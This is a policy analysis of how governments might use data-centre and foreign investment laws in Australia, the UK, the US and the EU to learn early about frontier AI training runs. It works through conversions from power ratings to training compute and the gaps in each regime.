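# Using infrastructure security laws to gain visibility into frontier AI training runs

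## What would a government need to know about a large training run, and when?

Governments hold many powers over data centres. Legislators wrote most of these powers to guard against sabotage, espionage and outages. Companies now train the most capable AI models in some of the same data centres, so the powers might also give a government early notice that a company is developing a very large model. The usefulness of that notice would depend on how training works and how many companies separate the data centre from the model's developer.

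### Training and its equipment

A training run is the continuous computation that produces or substantially updates an AI model. The model begins as a large set of numbers, called weights, that hold nothing useful. During pre-training, computers pass vast amounts of text and other data through the model, adjusting the weights a little each time to improve its predictions. Later stages build on the pre-trained model. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts.

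Engineers measure the work done in a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The total for a run is its training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares that total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's performance, measured in operations per second, is more like the car's speed. The difference matters for what follows because training compute is a property of a training run, whereas a building's computing capacity is a rate.

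To finish a large training run in weeks or months, a developer needs thousands of accelerators (chips built for AI calculations) working as one machine, with enough power and cooling to run them. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in its *Methodology* that a large AI data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of power delivered to its computers. Servers and networks account for $26 billion of that, and land, building and utility works for the rest. In late May 2026, the largest site in Epoch AI's database was Meta's Prometheus, with estimated computing capacity equivalent to 760,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest site had doubled every seven months since August 2024.

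### From the landowner to the developer

A training run can involve up to five kinds of company. A landowner holds the site. A facility operator runs the building, its power and its cooling. Its customers may install their own computers there, an arrangement called colocation. A cloud provider owns or leases the computers and rents out their capacity to customers who work remotely. A reseller may buy that capacity in bulk and rent it to others. Finally, the developer trains the model.

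Sometimes one company fills nearly every role, as Meta does at Prometheus. At other sites, the roles are split between companies. Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner and OpenAI as the user of the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, which its competitor Anthropic uses. At the Start Campus site in Sines, Portugal, the listed owner is Nscale and the listed user is Microsoft, which is also a cloud provider with its own customers. Each company in such a chain has a contract with the companies next to it and may know little about the others.

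### Five facts

"Is anyone training a large model here?" sounds like one question. For a government it breaks into five, and a law can answer some while leaving the others untouched:

1. Existence: a large computing site stands, or will stand, at a certain place.
2. Control: certain companies and people own it, run it and can give orders about it.
3. Capacity: it can do so many operations per second.
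4. Use: certain customers do the computing there.
5. Training: a large training run is planned or under way.

Anyone with the time and money to study satellite images can learn a lot about whether a data centre exists and how much computing capacity it has. Epoch AI finds sites by their cooling equipment, backup generators and substations, and uses local permits to identify the number of buildings, the generators and often the owner. It estimates the power available to the computers from the size and number of cooling units, then uses that to estimate the likely number of chips. But Epoch AI estimates that its database covered only 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a plausible range from 30% to 79%.

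It is harder to establish who uses a site. Epoch AI says that the arrangement between an AI company and the provider that rents it capacity is "often secret". Epoch's table lists neither an owner nor a user for the Cedar Rapids site that it projects will hold the record in November 2027. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a machine's location does not establish who uses it, since so many customers connect from elsewhere.

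An official also cannot infer from a data center's computing capacity that it is being used for training. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimated in May 2026 that the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity. They also use part of their share for experiments and for answering customers' requests. A government has reason to ask what a huge site is used for, but it would often be wrong to assume the answer is a large training run.

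### When each fact becomes available

A new site goes through a fairly regular sequence of stages, and a government can learn different facts at different points. "Early" here means before training ends, and preferably before it starts.

| Stage | What happens | What a government could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Land and power contract | A company secures a site and a grid connection | Existence; planned capacity, roughly |
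| Finance | Investors and lenders commit money | Control; possibly the main tenant |
| Construction | Buildings, cooling and substations go up | Existence and capacity, even from outside |
| Chip delivery | Engineers install and connect accelerators | Capacity, closely; who owns the chips |
| Start of training | The developer begins the run | Use and training, from the developer or perhaps its provider |
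| End of training | The weights are complete; testing and internal use follow | The same facts, too late to be early |
| Release | Customers get access | That the model exists |

The building stages usually leave a government a good deal of time. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports, citing Epoch AI, that data centers take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. But xAI, which Epoch AI lists as SpaceXAI, says in *Our gigafactory of compute* that it built Colossus in 122 days after others had told it to expect 24 months. A regulator that collects returns once a year could miss the entire construction of such a project.

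A bigger weakness of the sequence as a source of warning is that it runs only once per site. After the chips are installed, a developer can start one training run after another without buying land, raising money or pouring concrete. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month, whereas the original took 90 to 100 days. A government couldn't tell from an investment filing made two years earlier which of those runs is happening now.

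However, records of a training run exist before it starts. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that pre-training takes months of planning and dedicated reservations of hardware. The developer therefore knows about the run well in advance, and if it rents its chips, the provider has at least a record of the reservation.

A model's release is a poor signal for governments to rely on. In *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (5 December 2026), the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 described a chart from Anthropic with three internal models, dated August, September and November, that the company had not released. A government that waited for the product announcement would have been months behind on the August model.

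### What early notice is for

Governments have reason to know about large training runs because dangerous capabilities, such as help with designing biological weapons, should appear first in the models of a few large investors and spread to others later. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) support this in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, which models what happens as chips get cheaper and algorithms get better. Over time more people can afford a given level of performance, but the same improvements push the biggest spenders further ahead. A government can build defences before the capabilities spread, and it has more time to do so if it knows of the model from the beginning.

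Some precautions also have to come before the run, because training produces usable weights before it finishes, and a thief who copies them keeps the model permanently. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in November 2026 that his company had postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the security around its weights and the quality of its alignment (how reliably the model behaves as its makers intend). Anthropic delayed the run and disclosed the delay voluntarily. To check another company's security before a run, a government would first have to know that the run was coming.

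Government evaluators need staff, secure equipment and an agreement with the developer before they can test a model, and developers use new models internally before releasing them to customers. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve later models. Two weeks is a short time for an agency to make these preparations from scratch.

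### Why watch compute at all?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for governing AI through compute. Developing an AI system takes data, algorithms and compute. People can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost and move them unnoticed. Compute requires physical hardware, which makes it detectable (the clusters are large and draw a lot of power), excludable (a supplier can refuse to sell someone chips) and quantifiable (operations can be counted and reported). A few firms also dominate key steps in making the chips.

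This reasoning led to the compute threshold, which is an amount of training compute, or a computing capacity, above which a legal duty applies. Executive Order 14110, in force in the United States from October 2023 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using such thresholds to identify models that warrant notification and further scrutiny, but advises against treating them as a measure of danger.

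Sceptics reply that what a model can do, and what people do with it, matter far more than how many operations went into it. Events since 2024 have strengthened their case. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP, so the old American threshold would have missed them. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this "really bad news" for plans that rely on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, fairly answered that "most" leaves room for the very strongest models to have used more, but this only partly saves such plans.

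Compute is also a less reliable guide to capability than it used to be. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost identical pre-training results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, because reinforcement learning had improved the later ones. Anthropic's proposal for legislation (Anthropic, 2026) covers models by capability and adds revenue and spending thresholds to catch very large developers.

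The largest computing sites are far bigger than in 2024 and harder to hide, but a frontier training run no longer needs the whole of a record-size building. Prometheus, at its size in May 2026, could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two days if its chips reached 40% of their peak 8-bit speed. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) says that new methods could let developers spread a run over many smaller sites.

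These points weaken the case for using compute to rank models by danger. They matter less when compute is used for early notice, because a developer can estimate the operations it plans to use, while nobody can test the capabilities of a model that does not exist yet. The drawback is that lower thresholds catch many unremarkable models along with more of the efficient ones. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028.

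### Laws about buildings and laws about developers

Three kinds of infrastructure law could supply some of the five facts. Foreign investment review lets a government examine, block or put conditions on investments, mainly foreign ones, on grounds such as national security. An asset register is a government list of critical infrastructure that records who owns, controls and operates each asset. Operator reporting duties require companies that run data centres to give a regulator details of their facilities or of serious incidents.

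Laws aimed at AI developers are more direct, since the developer already knows about use and training. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* cites laws in California and New York that require frontier developers (those training models at or near the highest current capability) to publish safety frameworks and descriptions of their models' risks. However, a published framework doesn't give a government notice of a particular training run. At the US federal level, six companies signed an accord on safety practices at the White House in September 2026, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe its commitments as voluntary. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes further and proposes combining the two approaches. Developers would notify the government before a frontier run, and companies would also report large data centres and large cloud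 jobs for foreign customers.

If a government had to choose between infrastructure laws and a duty on developers to give notice before training, the duty would be the better choice. But infrastructure laws reach companies with buildings and equipment inside the country, even when the developer is abroad and unwilling to talk, and they give officials something to compare with what a developer tells them. It is much less certain whether these laws can reveal more than that a facility exists, who controls it and how much capacity it has.

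## How much does a data centre's power rating reveal about training?

Capacity is the easiest of the five facts for officials to collect under infrastructure laws. Legislators define it in megawatts, with some thresholds as low as 1 MW or 10 MW, while AI rules use the number of operations. An official who wants to know whether a site could host a run of 10^26 FLOP must convert megawatts into operations, which requires facts about the equipment that a power rating doesn't include.

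### From megawatts to operations

The conversion starts from the rated IT load, which is the electrical power that a data centre can supply to its computing equipment. Cooling and electrical losses come on top. Epoch AI puts the total power of a facility 20% to 50% above its IT power, so an official who knows only the size of the grid connection has to scale it down first. Then:

1. Divide the rated IT load by the power each accelerator needs, which gives the number of accelerators. Each chip's share of the rest of the server and the network counts too. For Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 server, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's own rated power by 1.74.
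2. Multiply by the peak speed of one accelerator, in operations per second.
3. Multiply by utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. They lose time waiting for data from memory and from one another.
4. Multiply by the duration in seconds. The result is the number of operations the site could perform.

A 10 MW site can power about 7,100 accelerators if each needs 1.4 kW. If each has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, about that of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, together they peak at 7.1 × 10^18 operations a second. At 40% utilisation they perform 2.9 × 10^18, so a training run of 10^26 operations would take 3.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 400 days. The time is inversely proportional to the power, so the same run would take 11 years at 1 MW, 40 days at 100 MW and about a week at 550 MW.

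### The same sum with the equipment of 2026

Epoch AI's estimates for individual sites allow a more current calculation of computing capacity per megawatt. In November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis had computing capacity equivalent to 1.11 million H100s on 946 MW, or about 1,175 per megawatt. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, had 818,000 H100 equivalents on 1,037 MW, or 789 per megawatt. For a site in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's own chips, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives 81,000 on 170 MW, or 476 per megawatt.

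Time to perform 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation:

| IT power | Example above | Colossus 2's equipment | New Carlisle's equipment | Horinger's equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 11 years | 3.4 years | 5.1 years | 8.4 years |
| 10 MW | 405 days | 124 days | 185 days | 307 days |
| 100 MW | 40 days | 12 days | 19 days | 31 days |
| 550 MW | 7.4 days | 2.3 days | 3.4 days | 5.6 days |

With Colossus 2's equipment, the run goes about 3.3 times faster than in the first example. A factor of two comes from rating chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI uses this rating because it believes most frontier runs now use 8-bit numbers. The remaining factor of about 1.6 comes from newer chips that do more work per watt.

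Data centres also use different chips, so the site with the highest power rating doesn't necessarily have the most computing capacity. New Carlisle has the highest power rating of any data centre in the world, but Colossus 2 has 36% more computing capacity on less power.

Utilisation is harder to estimate, and 40% may be too high. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed 15% to 35% for pre-training at two Chinese developers, whose chips have slower memory and connections than the H100. They assumed lower utilisation for reinforcement learning (5% to 20% in the article, 1% to 10% in its appendix), because the model spends much of that stage producing answers. At 10% utilisation, 10^26 operations on 100 MW of Colossus 2's equipment would take 50 days, compared with 12 days at 40%.

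Suppose an official knows that a site's rated load is exactly 100 MW and that accelerators take up all of it. If the equipment could be anything between Horinger's and Colossus 2's, and utilisation anything from 15% to 40%, the run could take between 12 and 82 days, which is a wide range for someone trying to schedule an inspection.

### How well can outsiders estimate the same figures?

Researchers already make this conversion without any legal powers, and their record gives a fair idea of what a compulsory return would add.

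At Google's data centre in Omaha, for example, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The cooling water flow stated in a permit implied almost the same capacity. For the Stargate site in Abilene, six sources, including substations, gas turbines and company statements, gave between 139 and 190 MW of total power per building. Epoch AI chose 147 MW as its estimate.

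Power estimates based on cooling equipment can be inaccurate. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be double or half what the model predicts, though Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. It expects its estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook one type of cooling for another and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips.

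Converting power to computing capacity also involves guesswork. Where Epoch AI doesn't know which chips are installed, it infers them from what the owner was buying about a quarter earlier. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) still gives a wide range for the equivalent number of H100s, from 1.25 to 2.19 million, with a middle estimate of 1.74 million.

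Rankings of sites are even less reliable. Epoch AI credited Meta's Prometheus with 760,000 H100 equivalents in May 2026, and in June expected it to pass a million by October. Prometheus is missing from Epoch AI's top five in November, although the fifth-ranked site had only 637,000. Epoch AI has presumably lowered its estimate or redrawn the site's boundaries. Analysts also disagree. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI found New Carlisle to be the first site to reach 1 GW, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth. A government could not easily settle that dispute from published work, because the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that SemiAnalysis sells its satellite-based model privately.

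A return filed by the operator would remove most of the uncertainty about power, and it would cover sites that outsiders have never found. It would reduce uncertainty about computing capacity much less unless it also included the number and model of the accelerators, which would be more useful than a more precise figure for megawatts.

### What else can fill a hundred megawatts?

The worked example assumed a site full of accelerators, all training one model. Real sites differ in several ways.

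A data centre's rated load describes its electrical supply, so it is the same whether customers install AI accelerators or the general-purpose servers that run websites and email. General-purpose servers add almost nothing to a large training run. Epoch AI avoids this problem by selecting AI sites first and then converting their power into computing capacity, but a regulator with only a list of power ratings could not tell which sites were used for AI.

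The rating also stays the same whether the halls are full or empty. Horinger has 170 MW today, and Epoch AI projects 351 MW for early 2028. If the operator registers the planned figure, an official would credit the site with about twice the power it has. Plans can also change. Microsoft paused the second phase at Fairwater in Wisconsin in January 2025. Even at a finished site, average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI.

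Even when the accelerators are installed and busy, much of their work is unrelated to training a frontier model. Epoch AI cites outside estimates that about half of Meta's AI computing in mid-2025 went to recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between answering users and research and development.

Most research and development compute goes to experiments, discarded models and the production of training data. Denain and Wu found that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The shares at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax were 12.3% and 22.6%. Final runs probably took a larger share of operations than of spending, because engineers keep chips busier in final runs than in experiments. If OpenAI's 2024 share also held in 2025, only about a twentieth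 of its total compute spending that year went on final runs.

A campus's total power rating can also overstate the largest training run the site could host. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 km apart as one data centre, whether or not a network joins them. Without a fast connection, two 100 MW buildings are much less suited to a single large run than one 200 MW building.

### The shrinking frontier run

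A developer's data centres have become a weak guide to how much compute it uses to train each model. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning. "In many cases they used considerably less," he wrote in a passage that backslashN quoted. Yet Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* put the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At the midpoint of Denain and Wu's assumptions (25% utilisation and $2.25 per chip-hour, in 16-bit arithmetic), a run of 10^26 operations costs about $250 million, or about a fortieth of that quarter's spending. Newer chips should make it cheaper.

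The Chinese outlet IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said outsiders had overestimated its training compute. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, gave his own estimates as an example. He had thought the Claude Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations, equivalent to training on about 50,000 H100s, and after the disclosure he cut his hardware estimate to about 25,000. He also noted that Anthropic had not said what kind of operations it was counting, which could change the hardware estimate by a factor of two or more.

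Kaplan credits much of this to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI measures this progress by combining the trend in models' test results with data on the compute used to train them, then statistically separating the effect of more compute from that of better software. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated algorithmic progress at about sixfold a year.

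A gain of that size quickly makes a fixed threshold outdated. If a model takes 10^26 operations to train today, an equally capable one would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. On 10 MW of Colossus 2's equipment, the training time would fall from 124 days to 21 after one year and to under four after two. By then, a 1 MW site could train the model in five weeks.

This probably exaggerates what small sites can do. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements help little in small runs and more in large ones. A developer with a few megawatts may therefore get less than the average gain. This objection is weaker for runs between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, which are already large.

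Training runs could also grow again. Epoch AI observed that the growth of training compute had slowed while companies kept building, so developers now have far more capacity than a single run needs. Nesov guesses that the model whose pre-training Anthropic postponed until January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. If so, it would use at least fifteen times as much compute as most of the company's 2026 models, and training it might require no new construction.

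### Where to set a power threshold

Power thresholds are useful for ruling out sites. To perform 10^26 operations within 90 days at 40% utilisation, a developer needs about 14 MW of Colossus 2's equipment. 1.4 MW is enough for 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act and the one Anthropic has recommended since June 2026. Legal thresholds of 10 MW and 1 MW therefore happen to be near useful values. Officials can rule out smaller sites with some confidence, provided the developer isn't combining several of them.

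Those values will soon be out of date. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, compared with every seven months for computing capacity, which implies about 40% more capacity per megawatt each year. The 14 MW figure would fall to about 10 MW within a year for that reason alone, and to under 2 MW if the government cared about a fixed level of capability and algorithms improved sixfold. A legislature that wants a power threshold should let a regulator revise it annually.

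Power ratings reveal little about how sites above the threshold differ. A 50 MW site with Colossus 2's equipment could perform 10^26 operations in 25 days, so nearly every large AI data centre qualifies, along with many data centres that have few or no accelerators. Raising the threshold to 500 MW would shorten the list to a handful of famous sites, but it would also exempt sites large enough to train most of the Claude models of 2026.

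To find the sites that matter, an official would need to ask how many accelerators each site has, how many can work on a single job, and which customers have reserved them. The official would need to ask the developer how it divides that compute between training, experiments and serving users. Anthropic has begun to publish figures on how it allocates its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, but it does so voluntarily.

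## What does foreign investment review reveal about AI data centres?

Foreign investment review lets officials question a company before it invests in a site, and in many cases the company may not complete the deal until they are satisfied. This gives officials much more leverage than an analyst studying satellite images has. However, they can use it only when someone buys, leases or starts something that the law covers, and a developer can train many models between deals.

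### From filing to conditions

In Australia, for example, a foreign investor planning a covered transaction applies to the government and pays a fee. The Australian Treasury's *Australia's Foreign Investment Policy* (2026) asks applicants to explain who is investing, what they are buying and how the deal is structured, including who will ultimately control the asset. Treasury then consults other departments and the national security agencies, and can ask the investor further questions. The Foreign Investment Review Board (FIRB), whose name people often use for the whole system, advises the Treasurer, a minister, who makes the decision.

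The Treasurer can let the deal proceed, with or without conditions, or prohibit it. The government approves the overwhelming majority of proposals and prohibits them only in the rare cases where conditions can't deal with the risk. An investor that breaks a condition can face civil or criminal penalties.

The Treasurer has 30 days to decide, and can add up to 90 days by writing to the investor and another 90 by publishing an interim order. A review can therefore take up to 210 days, longer than the 122 days xAI says it took to build Colossus. But the investor is supposed to wait for the decision, so a slow review delays the project, and officials still get their information before it goes ahead.

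### Which of the five facts does a filing contain?

A filing is most informative about who will own and direct an asset, because investment review exists to find that out. It also establishes that a business or site exists.

Foreign investment review is less certain to reveal a data centre's capacity. The Australian policy sets no megawatt threshold for review, and the published procedure does not require applicants to report how many accelerators they plan to use. Officials can ask for these figures, though, and an investor would struggle to explain a multi-billion-dollar campus without giving its planned power.

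What officials learn about how a data centre is used probably depends on the type of site. A builder with one large tenant has good reason to name that tenant, whose rent pays for the project. A colocation company with hundreds of customers might describe them only in broad categories, and a cloud provider's customers change constantly.

A filing is unlikely to mention a particular training run. For a new site, the investor may file a year or more before anyone can train there, when the developer hasn't yet designed the model. An investor buying an operating data centre could file in the middle of a run without mentioning it. The information also gets old. The law firm HSF Kramer, in *Foreign investment framework proposed reforms signal streamlining* (2026), reports that Australian approvals will stay valid for 24 months instead of 12, so an investor could complete a purchase based on a two-year-old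 description of the site.

### Australia's test depends on whose data a site holds

Since January 2021, foreign investors have had to notify the Treasurer before they start a "national security business" or acquire a direct interest in one, whatever the price (a "zero-dollar threshold"). A direct interest means a stake of at least 10%, or a smaller one that brings influence or control, according to the law firm Macpherson Kelley.

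A data centre's customers largely determine whether it counts as a national security business. The Australian Treasury's *Guidance Note 8* (2023) includes data centres and cloud providers that hold classified information, and those that store or process "business critical data" for a government or for the company responsible for a critical infrastructure asset. Such data includes personal information about at least 20,000 people and information needed to operate a critical infrastructure asset, according to Allens' *Expansion in scope of transactions subject to FIRB approval rules* (2021).

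Treasury illustrates the rule with an invented company, Damien's Data Centres, which stores classified material for the intelligence agencies. A foreign buyer must notify the Treasurer because the company does this work. An investor therefore has to find out who uses a data centre to know whether it must notify, and Treasury has to consider the same customers when it assesses the risk.

This is good evidence that FIRB examines a data centre's customers, but officials are looking for customers with secrets to protect. A customer that trains a very large model on public text has no special significance under the test, and a site that only trained models for a private developer could fall outside the definition.

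New construction is another gap, because Treasury only encourages foreign investors to notify it when they buy land for a data centre that the mandatory rules don't otherwise cover. Expanding an existing business may not require a filing either. In another of Treasury's examples, a foreign-owned gas storage company doubles its daily capacity from 50 to 100 terajoules, passing the 75-terajoule threshold that makes it a national security business. It needs no approval because it is still in the same line of business. By the same reasoning, a foreign-owned data centre company could probably install ten times as many accelerators without filing anything.

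The general investment rules close some of these gaps. Clifford Chance's *Australian FIRB reforms harder better faster stronger* (2026) gives the current threshold in non-sensitive sectors as A$347 million for private investors from countries without a trade agreement with Australia. The threshold is higher for investors from trade partners such as the United States. At Epoch AI's estimate of US$38 billion per gigawatt, even a 10 MW AI site costs about US$380 million, so many purchases would fall under the rules on price alone. State-owned investors have a zero-dollar threshold in every sector, which matters because sovereign wealth funds and public pension funds invest heavily in infrastructure.

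The Treasurer has a call-in power to review transactions that the parties did not have to notify and did not. It lasts for ten years after the deal and applies where the Treasurer sees a possible national security concern. An investor can remove that risk by notifying voluntarily. The owner of a large AI site might well do so, since ten years of uncertainty is expensive on a project of that size.

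### A wider infrastructure law means more filings

The definition of a national security business in the investment rules is taken largely from the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018. A company counts as a national security business if it has a direct interest in a critical infrastructure asset or is the asset's responsible entity, which is the company that must meet the Act's security duties for that asset. When Parliament adds a new class of assets to the Act, foreign investors in that class therefore have a duty to notify, even if the investment law is unchanged.

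Amendments in December 2021 expanded the list of critical infrastructure, and Treasury's guidance confirms that some deals moved from voluntary to mandatory notification as a result. Clayton Utz summarised the practical effect in the title of *Foreign investment threshold reduced to 10 for expanded list of Australian businesses*. MinterEllison's *Critical infrastructure changes expand the FIRB rules* warned that even a company supplying software to a big bank might fall under the new data storage category. More amendments took effect in April 2022, this time with no transitional arrangements for deals already under way.

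The same mechanism could work for AI. The Department of Home Affairs opened a consultation on the Act in 2026 with *Streamlining and Modernising the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018*. If Parliament defined some data centres as critical because of their capacity, a foreign investor would need approval for a 10% stake in one of them, no matter whose data it held. This would be an easy way for the government to learn who is buying into large AI sites. It would reveal nothing new about existing owners, because changing the definition isn't a transaction that needs approval.

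### What the 2026 reforms change

Treasury's current reforms mostly aim to speed up low-risk cases. From January 2027, it intends to decide all of these within 30 days. Investments in sensitive sectors, which under the policy include critical infrastructure and sensitive data, don't qualify, so many data centre deals will still get a full examination. Treasury also says it will, where possible, prioritise data centre proposals that meet the government's published expectations for such sites. This gives investors who want a quick decision a reason to volunteer more detail than the law requires.

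Another reform should help officials trace who controls data centre companies owned through several layers of foreign holding companies. At present, the law treats an investor with 20% of a parent company as if it held everything the parent owns. According to MinterEllison's *FIRB reforms confirmed*, the new rules will instead depend on material interests or genuine control. Some investors will no longer have to file, but certain offshore purchases higher in the ownership chain of an Australian national security business will need approval for the first time. The details depend on legislation, and lawyers from Linklaters, writing on Conventus Law, did not expect a draft before late 2026.

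### Britain also reviews British buyers

The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 applies to buyers of any nationality, including British ones. According to BCLP's *UK Investment Screening* (2026), UK investors took part in 72% of the notifications that the government accepted in the year to March 2026 and 52% of the deals it called in for review. US investors took part in 28% of the notifications and 23% of the called-in deals. The British government may therefore learn of a data centre business being sold by one British company to another, whereas a sale between two Australian companies would fall outside FIRB's review.

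Buyers must notify the government before they take more than 25% of a company that does specified work in any of 17 areas, which include AI and data infrastructure. The 2021 rules for data infrastructure focus on companies that handle data for public authorities, so a data centre full of accelerators but without public-sector customers could be sold without the buyer having to notify the government.

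In March 2026 the government decided to extend the data infrastructure category to all data centres that a third party operates, along with certain cloud and managed service providers (*National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations*, 2026). Several consultation respondents asked for a threshold to exclude less important sites. The government refused because a threshold might exempt small data centres that do critical work, and one group could buy up many sites that each fell below it.

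A rule with no size threshold also has an advantage for AI oversight, because officials don't need to revise it every year as chips improve. However, they will receive filings about many sites unrelated to AI. The words "third-party operated" also appear to exclude enterprise data centres, which an organisation runs only for its own use. The rule could therefore miss a developer that built and ran its own training site.

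By contrast, the government will narrow the AI category to focus on companies that create or modify AI systems, and drop most of those that only use them. Some respondents suggested thresholds for computing power, which would have tied British investment law directly to compute, but the government did not include one in its list of changes. Someone who bought more than 25% of a frontier developer would probably have to notify the government, but the rules would not make the company report how much compute its models take.

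These decisions will not bind anyone until new regulations are made. In its *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026), Dechert expected the government to put the regulations before Parliament during 2026. When BCLP reviewed the position on 8 September, the changes were still to come and the 2021 definitions still applied.

British officials review many deals but intervene in few. In the year to March 2026, they received 1,324 notifications and, of those they reviewed, cleared 95.6% without a detailed assessment. They called in 54 deals for detailed assessment. The government made nine final orders, binding decisions that impose conditions or block a deal, and three of them concerned data infrastructure. Officials took an average of 11 working days to accept a mandatory notification as complete, after which they have 30 working days for the first review. Paul, Weiss' *UK National Security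 and Investment Act 2025-26 annual report published* puts the length of complex cases at three and a half to four months.

Call-in can take much longer. A company with Chinese state-affiliated backers bought 80.2% of the British chip firm FTDI in December 2021, just before the Act came into force. The government called in the deal in November 2023 and ordered the buyer to sell a year later. That delay may be acceptable when the worry is long-term ownership of a chip company, but a frontier developer could finish several generations of models in the same three years.

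### CFIUS and the American blind spot

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury Secretary chairs, reviews deals that could give a foreign person control of an American business. In 2018 Congress extended these reviews to some smaller stakes in companies with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and to certain purchases and leases of land near military bases and other sensitive sites. Most filings are voluntary, but some deals involving critical technology or foreign governments require a filing. A full case can take 90 days, or 105 in extraordinary circumstances, before it reaches the President, who has another 15 days to decide.

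CFIUS has no general category for AI data centres, but its regulations classify data centres at submarine cable landing points as critical infrastructure. It can review deals involving other data centres because a foreigner is buying the business, because of the data the centres hold or because of their location.

The MineOne case shows that a site's location can matter to CFIUS, and that CFIUS may learn of a purchase late. In 2022 MineOne, a company with majority Chinese ownership, bought land in Wyoming within a mile of an air force base that operates nuclear missiles. It then used the land for cryptocurrency mining, which needs large amounts of power and specialised computers. Nobody filed the purchase with CFIUS, which learned of it from a member of the public. In May 2024 President Biden ordered the company to sell the land. Voluntary filing is a poor way to find a large computing site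 in an ordinary industrial park, given that CFIUS at first missed one beside a missile base.

When CFIUS finds a risk it can manage, it negotiates a mitigation agreement. The companies might promise to keep the foreign owner away from certain data, appoint a security officer, admit auditors and send regular reports, and a government agency then monitors their compliance. Officials can use such terms to learn a good deal about who has access to a data centre's equipment.

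Foreign investment review doesn't cover an American developer that builds in the United States with American money. Meta, for example, can add halls to its Prometheus data centre this way without a CFIUS review. If Meta invests in Australia, it may have to explain its ownership and plans to the Australian Treasury as a foreign investor. An ally can therefore use investment review to learn about an American company's sites on its territory, but the US government learns nothing from it about the company's larger domestic sites. This is a serious limitation because so much frontier training takes place in the United States.

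### The EU is moving towards a common minimum

In the European Union, each country runs its own screening system. Under a 2019 regulation, national authorities inform the European Commission and one another about the investments they screen. They may consider an investment's effects on data processing and storage, and on critical technologies such as AI. The regulation doesn't require any country to have a screening system.

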